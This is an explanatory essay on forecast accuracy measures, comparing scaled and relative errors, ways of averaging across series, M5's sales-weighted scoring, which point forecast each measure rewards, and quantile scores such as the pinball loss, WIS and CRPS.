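The MASE works well for a series with a steady trend. If a series climbs by 10 a month, its average step is 10 in both the first year and the last, and Hewamalage and colleagues count this among the measure's advantages. The MASE works less well when a series grows by a constant percentage, because the steps keep getting larger. A history of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has an average step of 3.75. If the next value is 32, the naive forecast misses by 16 and has a scaled error of 4.3, even though the series has doubled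 as it did in every earlier period. Chen and colleagues object to constant scales for this kind of reason, and argue that the divisor should follow the size of the series from one observation to the next.

### Dividing by the average level

Some researchers divide errors by the average of the historical values instead of the average step. This average is 1016 for L and 10.8 for S, so P's average score is 0.190 and Q's is 0.061. The result can be read like a percentage, so it is easier to explain than the MASE. It also works for flat histories, and on sales data the divisor is zero only if the product has never sold.

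Dividing by the average of a series has a drawback, because the level of a series may have little to do with how much it varies. A city's population and a stock's trading volume might both average a million, but an error of 50,000 would be serious for the population and unremarkable for the trading volume. The average also depends on where the zero of the scale lies, as percentage errors do.

Trends and breaks also distort errors that are divided by the historical average. If sales grew steadily from 100 to 1000, that average is 550, so an error of 50 counts as 9% although it is only 5% of current sales. Hewamalage and colleagues show that two series with identical outcomes and forecasts can receive different scores just because one had a different level years ago. They complain that competitions and papers keep introducing new measures, sometimes without recognising that dividing by the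 mean doesn't solve the scaling problem for series with strong trends.

### Standardised data in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually remove scale before they forecast, by subtracting the average of each series from every value and dividing the result by the standard deviation, s. *LagNet* (2026), which introduces a model for long-range forecasting, follows the usual practice on eight public datasets. It computes the average and standard deviation from the training data alone, uses them to standardise the later data, and reports the MSE and MAE on the standardised values.

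The averages cancel when one standardised value is subtracted from another, so a standardised error is e/s. The MAE on standardised data is the ordinary MAE divided by s, and the MSE is the ordinary MSE divided by s². Differences in units therefore no longer distort squared errors on unlike series, which caused trouble in the first M-Competition.

| Divisor | Value for L | Value for S | Weight of a one-unit error on S relative to L | Average score of P | Average score of Q |
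|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past step | 40 | 2 | 20 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| Historical average | 1016 | 10.8 | 94 | 0.190 | 0.061 |
| Standard deviation | 19.6 | 0.98 | 20 | 2.30 | 1.28 |

The scores in the table come from absolute errors. On standardised data, the MSE is 8.46 for P and 1.69 for Q. Q has the lower error every time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same weights as the MASE because the histories of L and S have the same shape.

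The weights from standardising and from the MASE diverge when a series has a trend. If L had risen from 840 to 1000 in steps of 40, its average step would still be 40, but its standard deviation would be 56.6 instead of 19.6. Errors on L would then count about a third as much as before on standardised data, while their weight under the MASE would not change.

The standard deviation is the RMSE from forecasting every period of the history with the historical average, so a standardised MSE of 1 corresponds to that benchmark and not to the naive forecast. The historical average is a sensible benchmark for a series that fluctuates around a fixed level, but a very weak one for a series that wanders or grows. For example, a series that rises by 1 every hour for 1200 hours has a standard deviation of about 346. A method that misses by 10 looks excellent, with a standardised squared error of 0.0008,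 even though this is a hundred times that of the naive forecast, which misses by 1 when forecasting one hour ahead.

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) describes how researchers in long-range forecasting report the MSE and MAE on a fixed set of datasets, usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, and claim superiority on the basis of small reductions. Without the naive forecast's score on the same data, a reader can't tell whether a low MSE reflects a good model or a training period with a large standard deviation.

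*Dualformer* (2026), another paper introducing a forecasting model, also describes standardised scores as hard to interpret, but attributes this to the original scale of the data. That can't be quite right, since a change of units multiplies the errors and the standard deviation, s, by the same factor. The scores are hard to interpret because a reader who doesn't know s can't convert them back to the original units. *Dualformer* converts its predictions to those units for four datasets and reports that the errors look larger, as they must wherever s is greater than 1.

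A related measure, the root relative squared error (RSE), takes its scale from the test data. It divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the square root of the summed squared deviations of the actual values from their average. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the benchmark is then the average of the test values, pooled over all the series. Nobody could have used that average as a forecast, because calculating it requires knowing the outcomes. Since the formula applies a single divisor to the whole collection, series with large numbers still dominate the result.

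## Combining series into one number: means, medians and weights

After the division, the scores have no units, but each method still has a separate score for every series, and competition organizers want a single number per method. In the running example, P's MASE is 0.25 on L and 2 on S, and Q's is 0.75 on L and 0.5 on S.

| Average over L and S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.125 | 0.625 |
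| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Q ranks first by both means, but its lead is 44% by the arithmetic mean and only 13% by the geometric mean. P is worse than the scale unit of 1 by the arithmetic mean, which adds its two scores, so the 2 on S outweighs the 0.25 on L. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead, and P comes out well below 1 because a score of a quarter more than offsets a score of 2.

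### Should halving an error cancel doubling one?

Davydenko and Fildes argue that the MASE is biased towards overrating the benchmark because it takes an arithmetic mean of ratios. If a method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and double on another, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25, as it would be for the RAEs of single forecasts, while the geometric mean is 1. Reducing the benchmark's MAE from A to B lowers the sum of the ratios by 1 − B/A, but increasing it from B to A on another series raises the sum by A/B − 1, which is always more.

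Whether it is a bias depends on what the errors cost. If the benchmark misses by 10 units on both series, the method misses by 5 on one and 20 on the other. The method's errors then total 25 units and the benchmark's total 20, so if every unit costs the same, the method is 25% worse. The arithmetic mean of relative MAEs is appropriate when the benchmark's average error costs the same amount on every series, which organisers rarely have any reason to believe.

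A better argument for the geometric mean is that, as with the GMRAE, the ranking doesn't depend on the benchmark. Over the two forecast periods, the naive forecast has an MAE of 30 on L and 1 on S. The table shows averages of the relative MAEs with two different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Arithmetic mean, P | Arithmetic mean, Q | Geometric mean, P | Geometric mean, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 2.17 | 1 | 1.15 | 1 |
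| P's forecasts | 1 | 1.625 | 1 | 0.87 |

By the arithmetic mean, Q wins when the naive forecast is the benchmark, but P wins when P itself is the benchmark. By the geometric mean, Q's score is 87% of P's in both rows. The Modern Forecasting blog post *Are you sure you're precise?* gives an example with 111 monthly population series from M3. With the naive forecast as the benchmark, a method called CES scored 0.634 and an automatic exponential smoothing procedure scored 0.880. With exponential smoothing as the benchmark, CES scored 0.721, which is 0.634 divided by 0.880.

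The same cancellation has a larger consequence. The geometric means of the plain MAEs in the running example are 6.3 for P and 5.5 for Q, and Q's is again 87% of P's. Any divisor that is one fixed number per series, whether it is a benchmark's error, the average past step or the historical average, changes the level of the scores but not the ranking. An organiser who takes a geometric mean over series therefore doesn't need to settle the argument between relative and scaled measures in order to name a winner. (Percentage errors are an exception, because their divisor changes from period to period.)

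### The average relative MAE and the expert adjustments

Davydenko and Fildes built their own measure on this mean. For each series i they compute rᵢ, the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's MAE over the same nᵢ forecasts. The average relative MAE over m series is

AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)).

The exponents give more weight to series with more forecasts. If r is 1/2 on a series with 30 forecasts and 2 on one with 10, the result is 0.71, an average improvement of 29%. With only one forecast per series, the formula reduces to the GMRAE, which favors methods that make many tiny errors and a few huge ones. In Davydenko and Fildes's experiments, this distortion became negligible with more than four forecasts per series.

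They applied the measure to data from the consumer-goods manufacturer whose experts revised the software's sales forecasts. The data cover 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. The experts raised 3394 forecasts and lowered 1385. Each cell gives the accuracy of the software's forecasts, followed by the accuracy of the experts' versions.

| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All adjusted forecasts |
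|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9%, 61.5% | 70.5%, 45.1% | 47.9%, 56.9% |
| MAPE without the most extreme 2% | 31.0%, 40.6% | 48.7%, 30.1% | 34.5%, 37.2% |
| MdAPE | 25.5%, 20.7% | 23.9%, 17.3% | 25.0%, 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.90 |
| Error divided by average sales | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.37 |
| GMRAE | 1, 0.93 | 1, 0.70 | 1, 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1, 0.96 | 1, 0.71 | 1, 0.90 |

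Lowering the forecasts improved accuracy by every measure. Raising them made accuracy much worse by the MAPE, made no difference by the MASE and helped a little by the AvgRelMAE. Davydenko and Fildes attribute the MAPE result to how the effect of adjustments varied with sales within each product. Raising a forecast tended to help more when actual sales were higher (average rank correlation 0.47), while lowering one tended to help less (−0.44). The experts' worst increases therefore fell in months with low sales, when an error of a given size is a larger percentage of sales.

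The MASE performs better here than their criticism of it suggests. The experts' adjustments improved the forecasts by about 6% overall on the MASE and 10% on the AvgRelMAE, and a manager would draw the same conclusion from either. A simple count also slightly favours the experts, since 57% of their adjustments improved the forecast.

### Medians and trimming

Organisers who distrust means can take the median of the series' scores. Like the MdAPE, the median isn't affected by very large errors, which is a strength but also a weakness when those errors matter. Davydenko and Fildes add that a ranking by medians, like one by arithmetic means, can change with the benchmark.

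Trimming, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, is a compromise. It works poorly on percentage errors because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so nearly all the effect comes from dropping the highest values. Trimming 2% of them cut the MAPE of the raised forecasts by a third, from 61.5% to 40.6%. For errors divided by average sales, trimming 5% changed the overall result from slightly worse (a rise from 0.36 to 0.37) to slightly better (a fall from 0.33 to 0.31). The logarithms of relative MAEs are more symmetric, and trimming 5% of those moved the AvgRelMAE only from 0.90 to 0.89.

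### The case against the geometric mean

Computer engineers had the same dispute in the 1980s over how to summarise a machine's speed on several test programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results divided by those of a reference machine. Davydenko and Fildes rely on their argument. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that a geometric mean doesn't correspond to the time a user waits.

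Smith used one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples. Two programs make up 60% and 40% of a workload. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on them, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted arithmetic means are 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y needs more time for the work. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which make Y look faster. The geometric mean gives this order whichever machine is the reference, and Smith called it "consistently wrong". He advised adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total.

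Forecasters can't generally follow that advice. Running times in seconds can be added across programs, but adding raw errors across unlike series is what went wrong in the first M-Competition. Where the errors do have a common cost, Smith's objection applies in full. If a unit of error costs £1 on both L and S, P costs less than Q, yet Q still ranks first by the geometric mean. Q would rank first whatever the price of a unit of error on each series, because the price multiplies both methods' errors on that series by the same number and cancels, as a change of units does.

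Very small errors can sharply lower the GMRAE, and a very small relative MAE on one series can do the same to a geometric mean across series. Suppose a method matches the benchmark on nine series and has a relative MAE of 0.001 on the tenth. Its geometric mean is 0.50, the same as for a method that halves the benchmark's error on all ten, although their arithmetic means are 0.90 and 0.50 respectively.

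An MAE of exactly zero still makes the geometric mean unusable, but Modern Forecasting regards such cases as rare, since they require a perfect forecast in every period. The post's example is a bar that knows it will sell 500 bottles of beer a day because someone has ordered them in advance. The post acknowledges that slow-moving products can also produce zeros, and suggests a simple average as the benchmark for those. This keeps zeros out of the divisor, but the method being evaluated can still have an MAE of zero. A product that sells on one day in ten, at random, has about a 5% chance of selling nothing for 28 days, and a method that predicts zero throughout will then have an MAE of zero. Davydenko and Fildes would replace a zero MAE with a small number such as 0.001 and trim the extreme ratios that result. If more than about 30% of the series are affected, they instead count the series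 on which each method wins.

### Weighting by sales in M5

So far each series has counted equally, or in proportion to its number of forecasts. M5's organisers chose the weights deliberately. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a two-step measure, the weighted root mean squared scaled error or WRMSSE. The first step computes the RMSSE of each series over the 28 days of the test, which removes its scale. (They used squared errors because they wanted forecasts of average sales.) The past steps in the divisor count only from the first day on which the product sold, since Walmart introduced many products partway through the data. The second step is a weighted sum:

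WRMSSE = w₁ × RMSSE₁ + w₂ × RMSSE₂ + … + w₄₂₈₄₀ × RMSSE₄₂₈₄₀.

The weight w of a series is proportional to its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the history. The second step therefore reintroduces economic size, which the first step removed.

In the running example, the winner depends on the prices. The shop sold 2040 units of L and 22 of S in the last two periods of the history. If both cost $1, L has 99% of the weight, and P wins with 0.27 against 0.75 for Q. If S costs $100 and L still costs $1, S has 52% of the weight, and Q wins with 0.62 against 1.16 for P.

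M5's series overlap, because the organisers added up the sales of 3049 products in ten stores in every way that seemed useful.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total sales | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | Category in a state | 9 |
| 7 | Department in a state | 21 |
| 8 | Category in a store | 30 |
| 9 | Department in a store | 70 |
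| 10 | Product | 3049 |
| 11 | Product in a state | 9147 |
| 12 | Product in a store | 30,490 |

Each of the 12 levels in M5 contains the same sales, divided up differently, so each has a twelfth of the total weight. The single series at level 1 counts as much as all 30,490 at level 12 together. Levels 1 to 9 contain 154 series, or 0.4% of the collection, but have three quarters of the weight. This concentration is deliberate, unlike in the first M-Competition, where five series happened to dominate the squared errors.

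Makridakis and colleagues give business reasons for M5's weights. A retailer gains most from accurate forecasts of the series that bring in the most revenue, and it makes decisions at every level, from a single shelf to the whole company. Since the competition didn't concern any particular decision, they saw no reason to favour one level over another. M4, by contrast, had given all its series equal weight, which is easier to defend when the series are unrelated.

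However, sales are only a rough guide to what errors cost. Suppose two products each bring in $1000 a day, but one normally varies by $10 from day to day and the other by $100. Forecasts that miss by $50 every day have an RMSSE of about 5 for the first product and 0.5 for the second. Because the products have equal sales, they get equal weights, so the same loss of money counts ten times as much for the steadier one.

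### How much the top levels decided

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, examined how stable the resulting ranking was. Nearly all the leading teams trained machine-learning models on many products at once, forecast each product in each store, and summed these forecasts for the higher levels. Ma and Fildes built two such models with the winner's input variables. One forecasts a day at a time, using its earlier forecasts as inputs, and the other forecasts all 28 days directly. They tested both on five successive 28-day periods. The last two were the competition's validation period, when teams could see their scores, and the final period, which decided the prizes.

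| WRMSSE | Day by day, validation | Day by day, final | Direct, validation | Direct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.213 | 0.537 | 0.565 | 0.188 |
| Products in single stores | 0.814 | 0.867 | 0.835 | 0.872 |
| All twelve levels | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.510 |

For products in single stores, the day-by-day model was slightly better in all five periods. For total sales, the better model changed from one month to the next, and the ranking on the overall score changed with it. Ma and Fildes attribute this to the way errors add up, which the models' training did not take into account. If forecasts for 1000 products each miss by one unit in random directions, the total is typically off by about 32, but if they all miss in the same direction, perhaps because of extreme weather, it is off by 1000.

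Ma and Fildes conclude that the final rankings were "somewhat of a lottery". The team in fourth place was surprised by its result, because its method had done poorly in earlier periods. The problem arose partly from using a single test period, and Ma and Fildes recommend using several. The weights made it worse by basing most of the score on 154 closely related series, whose errors tend to rise and fall together.

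The weights also allowed a method to do very well overall while losing on most of the series. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared the top entries with the organisers' best benchmark, an exponential smoothing procedure. By MSE, the winner beat the benchmark on 58.5% of the series. The runner-up beat it on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to its whole-number forecasts. Yet both were more than 20% better than the benchmark by WRMSSE, because products in single stores make up 71% of the series but have only a twelfth of the weight. The runner-up would be a better choice than the benchmark for a head office planning next month's total sales, but perhaps not for a store manager restocking shelves.

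Even for the store manager, a more accurate forecast may not change anything. Kolassa gives the example of a store that will sell 3 units in a week, has none left, and can order only in packs of 8. It will order one pack whether the forecast is 4 or 6. At one European retailer, stores could order single units of only 168 of 929 products, and the most common pack size was 12.

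## Which forecast each measure rewards

Kolassa's store would order the same pack for a forecast of 4 or 6, but a competition scores the two differently, so an entrant has to decide which number to submit. Suppose a market stall will sell between 10 and 50 kilograms of cherries tomorrow, with every amount in that range equally likely. Even a forecaster who knows these probabilities has to reduce them to one number, a point forecast, and the best number depends on how the organisers measure the error.

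Under squared errors, the best forecast is the mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute errors, it is the median, the amount that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Raising the forecast by a gram adds a gram to the absolute error if sales turn out lower than the forecast and removes a gram if they turn out higher, so raising it reduces the expected error until the two cases are equally likely, which happens at the median. A squared error changes by more when the error is already large, so the best forecast depends on the sizes of the possible errors as well as their probabilities, which makes it the mean. For the cherries, the mean and the median are both 30.

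Under percentage errors, the extra gram matters more when sales are low, because the divisor is smaller. If sales are y, the gram changes the error in proportion to 1/y. The best forecast f is the one at which these changes balance:

∫ from 10 to f of (1/y) dy = ∫ from f to 50 of (1/y) dy.

This gives ln(f/10) = ln(50/f), so f² = 10 × 50 = 500 and f is about 22.4. The table shows the average errors to expect from the two forecasts.

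| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| √500, about 22.4 | 192 | 11.5 | 38.2% |
| 30 | 133 | 10 | 44.1% |

A stall holder who minimised the MAPE would forecast too little on 69% of days, so the measure is biased toward low forecasts.

When the distribution is lopsided, all three forecasts differ. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a gamma distribution in which most outcomes are small and a few are large. Its mean is 2, its median is 1.678, and the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 0.693.

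In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on M4, Kolassa (2020) concluded that asking for the best point forecast makes little sense until someone has chosen the measure. A forecaster has, at least implicitly, a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and different measures reward different one-number summaries of it.

### The statistician and the pessimist

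*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting 2009, published in a statistics journal in 2011) showed how badly a competition can go wrong if its organisers ignore which forecast each measure rewards. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and predicts each day's true mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

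| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by actual value | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, beats the statistician on absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist beats her when the divisor is the forecast. (The percentage errors are enormous because the simulated values often come very close to zero.)

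Mr. Bayes is the name for the same statistician once she knows which measure will apply. For squared errors she still submits the mean. For absolute errors she submits the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here. For percentage errors she submits 0.0000000001, since in this simulation a smaller forecast always has a lower expected score. For errors divided by the forecast, she submits 2.366 times the mean. Her knowledge of the asset is the same under every measure, but she now has the best score on each of them. Her score on squared errors is the same as before.

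Gneiting argues that requesting "some" point forecast and then applying "some" measure is "not a meaningful endeavor". He concludes that organisers should either announce the measure in advance, so that entrants can work out the best forecast for it, or name the summary of the probability distribution they want, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that is consistent for that summary. A measure is consistent for the mean if, whatever the distribution, no forecast has a lower expected score than the mean.

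Gneiting found the problem outside competitions too. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including the RMSE and the MAPE. Its staff could not minimise both, because the RMSE rewards the mean and the MAPE rewards a lower value. Gneiting would let participants in competitions submit a separate forecast for each measure when the measures have different best forecasts. M4 instead averaged two such measures over a single set of forecasts.

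### Fixed and changing divisors

Dividing the error by a number the forecaster already knows does not change which forecast is best. If d is the average past step of a series, the expected scaled error is the expected absolute error divided by d, so the same forecast minimises both. The MASE therefore rewards the median of each series, as the MAE does, and squared scaled errors reward the mean. Fixed weights on the series do not change the best forecasts either, as long as the entrant can choose each one separately.

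The actual value is a different kind of divisor because it depends on the outcome. Gneiting proved that when a measure is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best forecast is the one that would be best under the original measure if the probability of each outcome were multiplied by w(y) and the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 1. For the MAPE, w(y) is 1/y, so the best forecast is the median of a reweighted distribution in which sales of 10 kilograms get five times the weight of sales of 50. Gneiting calls it the median of order −1.

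A benchmark's error in the same period also depends on the outcome. If the actual value lands very close to the benchmark's forecast, the benchmark's error is tiny, and dividing any other forecast's error by it gives a huge ratio. If the benchmark forecasts 20 kilograms of cherries, the expected relative absolute error is infinite for every forecast except 20, which always scores 1. An entrant scored by the ordinary average of these ratios could do no better than copy the benchmark. This makes it less surprising that the naive forecast ranked first by that average in Chen and colleagues' analysis of M3.

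Removing scale doesn't have to move the target away from the mean. QLIKE, a measure that economists use for forecasts of volatility, is

y/f − ln(y/f) − 1.

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast, so it is scale-free, but it requires positive values. If the possible outcomes have mean μ, the part of the expected score that depends on the forecast f is μ/f + ln f. Its slope, −μ/f² + 1/f, is zero when f = μ, so QLIKE rewards forecasting the mean.

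Squared error and QLIKE can still rank two imperfect methods differently. If the true mean is 100, a forecast of 60 has an expected squared error 1600 above the minimum, and a forecast of 150 is 2500 above it. Under QLIKE, the forecast of 60 is 0.156 above the minimum and the forecast of 150 is only 0.072 above it, so the order reverses. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) credits the econometrician Andrew Patton with showing that such reversals can persist even with unlimited data. Even when an organiser asks for the mean, the ranking of entrants who miss it depends on the measure, so it is safer to announce both the target and the measure.

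### Products that usually sell nothing

The gap between the mean and the median is widest on intermittent series. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the other 40%. Its mean daily sales are 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, and its median is 0.

| Forecast | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 25 = 10 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 |

The MAE is lowest for a forecast of 0, and the MSE is lowest for a forecast of 2. Dividing by the average past step would not change either result, so the MASE is also lowest for a forecast of 0. The MAPE is undefined on most days. If software skipped those days, the MAPE would be lowest for a forecast of 5, because only the days on which the product sold would count.

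When a product sells nothing on most days, a forecast of zero for every day is correct more often than any other, but a shop that relied on it would stock nothing. Makridakis and colleagues chose squared scaled errors for M5 partly because many of its series were intermittent like this, and absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero on them.

(The square root in the RMSSE blurs this slightly. Over a single day, the root of a squared error is just the absolute error, and a forecast of 0 would win again. Over M5's 28 days, if sales on different days are independent, the best constant forecast for the product above is about 1.98, so the root hardly matters.)

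M5's structure gave another reason. Teams submitted forecasts only for individual products in individual stores, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for departments, states and all ten stores together. The means of product sales add up to the mean of total sales, but medians generally do not add up this way. For 1000 independent products like the one above, the best forecast of each by MAE is 0, so the forecast of their total is also 0, but total sales would almost always be between 1800 and 2200. No set of product forecasts could have been best by MAE for both the individual products and their total.

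*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* makes this case in general and calls it "inherently nonsensical" to use the MAPE to judge forecasts that must add up. By MAPE, the best forecasts for two uncorrelated products with the gamma distribution described earlier add up to 1.386, but the best forecast of their total is 2.674. The paper accepts absolute errors for symmetric distributions, but daily sales of slow-moving products are not symmetrically distributed.

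Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, tested how often this leads to the wrong winner. They simulated products that sold in either 20% or 50% of periods, in quantities that were nearly constant or highly variable. They then applied three methods: a version of Croston's method, which separately estimates the size of each sale and the gap between sales; simple exponential smoothing; and a forecast of zero throughout. They assumed that a sound measure should rank the methods in that order.

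The MAE, the median absolute error and the MAPE without the zeros all ranked the forecasting methods in the wrong order on some types of demand. Percent Better was more reliable, although some of its margins were tiny and it once tied the first two methods. Of the established measures tested, only the MSE ranked the methods correctly every time, but it too became unreliable in further experiments on demand that came in streaks.

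Their assumption is debatable for streaky demand. If a sale today makes one tomorrow more likely, it may be right to rank a method that reacts to recent sales above Croston's. A ranking that puts a constant forecast of zero first is much harder to defend, at least for someone who has to stock the shelves.

Prestwich and colleagues proposed comparing each forecast with the underlying average demand instead of with actual sales. This produced the expected order in the main simulations, where they knew the average. With real data, the organisers would have to estimate it, perhaps with a moving average, and would risk favouring the methods that most resembled their estimate.

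### Fitting by one standard and scoring by another

The choice of error measure affects which forecasts are favored in evaluation as well as in fitting, though some forecasters accept this only for fitting. Modern Forecasting points out that choosing the method with the lowest MAE also means choosing the one whose forecasts are closest to the median. A model fitted by squared errors and scored by absolute errors is therefore fitted to forecast the mean but judged on how well it forecasts the median.

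Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see machine-learning papers in which this biases the comparison. Researchers train their own method to minimise absolute errors and all its rivals to minimise squared errors, then compare them by MAE. On the product that sells 5 units on 40% of days, a perfectly trained new method would forecast 0 and a perfectly trained rival would forecast 2. The new method's MAE would be 17% lower, although neither method had learned more about the product than the other.

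Fildes and Makridakis took the opposite view in *Forecasting and loss functions*, concluding that a mismatch did not affect the results of forecasting competitions. In 1991, Makridakis and Hibon tested this directly in *Exponential smoothing*, fitting three smoothing methods to the 1001 M-Competition series with a variety of symmetric and asymmetric penalties for errors. Contrary to their expectations, the choice of penalty did not affect accuracy on the held-back observations in the great majority of cases.

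More recent support comes from *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study of whether a mismatch hurts and whether the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods. It judged methods by their average rank and found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between those of the same type, such as two percentage errors.

These results are believable for the kind of data the M-Competition used, because the forecasts that different measures reward are often close together. When all outcomes between a and b are equally likely, the mean and the median are both (a + b)/2, and the best forecast by MAPE is √(ab). If the range is 90 to 110, these are 100 and about 99.5. A forecaster who aimed at the wrong one would score almost as well, whereas the same mistake in the cherry example puts the forecast off target by a quarter.

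The choice of methods in the 1991 test probably mattered too. A simple exponential smoothing forecast is a weighted average of past values, whichever penalty the analyst used to set the weights. On the intermittent product, it would usually stay well above 0 even if the analyst fitted it by absolute errors. A flexible machine-learning model, however, can learn to predict 0 every day if that minimises the penalty. The finding that penalties rarely matter for exponential smoothing is therefore weak evidence about the models that dominated M5, or about daily sales in single stores.

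There is some contrary evidence even for smoothing methods. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz's improved results on the telephone data came partly from fitting by absolute errors, though they also made other changes.

Fildes and Makridakis were right that people use a single forecast for many purposes, but this is a problem for all point forecasts. A retailer may need the mean to predict revenue, and the level that demand will exceed on only one day in twenty to decide how much stock to hold. For the product above, these are 2 and 5, so no single number can serve both purposes. If the forecaster gave the probabilities of 0 and 5 instead, the retailer could calculate both.

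## The same problem for forecasts given as probabilities

Some competitions ask for probabilities. M5 had a second contest on the same Walmart data, described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022). Entrants had to forecast nine quantiles of each series (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*). The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome has a probability τ of not exceeding. For example, demand will exceed its 0.95 quantile on only one day in twenty. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting weekly forecasts from research teams in April 2020, asked for 23 quantiles of the number of deaths in each state.

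### Three scores in the units of the data

The usual score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If the forecast of the quantile at level τ is q and the outcome is y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) when y is above q, and
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise.

At the 0.95 level, the penalty is 0.95 for a forecast that is one unit too low and 0.05 for one that is one unit too high. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected penalty until the outcome is 19 times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it, which happens at the true 0.95 quantile.

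The weighted interval score (WIS) is twice the pinball loss, averaged over all the requested quantiles. The doubling makes the loss at the median equal to the absolute error. Suppose a forecaster expects 50 deaths in a state and gives a 50% chance that the number will be between 40 and 60, and 30 people die.

| Level | Forecast | Twice the pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 2 × 0.75 × 10 = 15 |
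| 0.5 | 50 | 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 2 × 0.25 × 30 = 15 |

The WIS is 50/3, or about 16.7. Its name comes from an equivalent formula that adds the width of each prediction interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, work through the same interval and outcome, and get a width of 20 and a penalty of 40. (They call the 40 a penalty for underprediction, although the forecast was too high.)

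For a forecast that gives a whole probability distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Take the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the other 40%. A forecaster who states these probabilities scores 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 on a day without sales and 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 on a day with sales, an average of 1.2. One who lowers the chance of a sale to 10% averages 1.65, and no figure does better than 40%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can never expect to improve it by stating probabilities they don't believe. The pinball loss, the WIS and the CRPS are all proper.

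With many evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS is close to the CRPS. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, found almost perfect agreement between the two when they compared 26 influenza models.

All three scores are in the same units as the data. When a forecaster assigns all the probability to one number, the WIS and the CRPS equal the absolute error, so recording L in hundreds still reverses the ranking of P and Q.

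Deaths in different states share a unit, but large states still dominate an average. Cramer and colleagues left the national forecasts out of their averages because those scores would have outweighed the others. They also left out the territories because forecasting zero deaths in a small territory is easy, and including them would have lowered the average error of any team that submitted forecasts for them.

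Bracher and colleagues defend the extra weight on large states. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 die. This is the same argument made earlier for using original units when products have equal costs. It is strong if the purpose is to plan for deaths, but weaker if the purpose is to find out which team understands epidemics best.

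### Dividing by past errors or by a rival's score

The M5 organisers divided each series' pinball loss by the average size of its past day-to-day changes, as the MASE does. They averaged the results over the nine quantiles and weighted the series by dollar sales. Bracher and colleagues describe the measure as a scaled version of the WIS, based on the median and the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. Because the divisor is fixed before anyone forecasts, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe. As with other scaled errors, the divisor is unreliable when a series' history is short or nearly flat.

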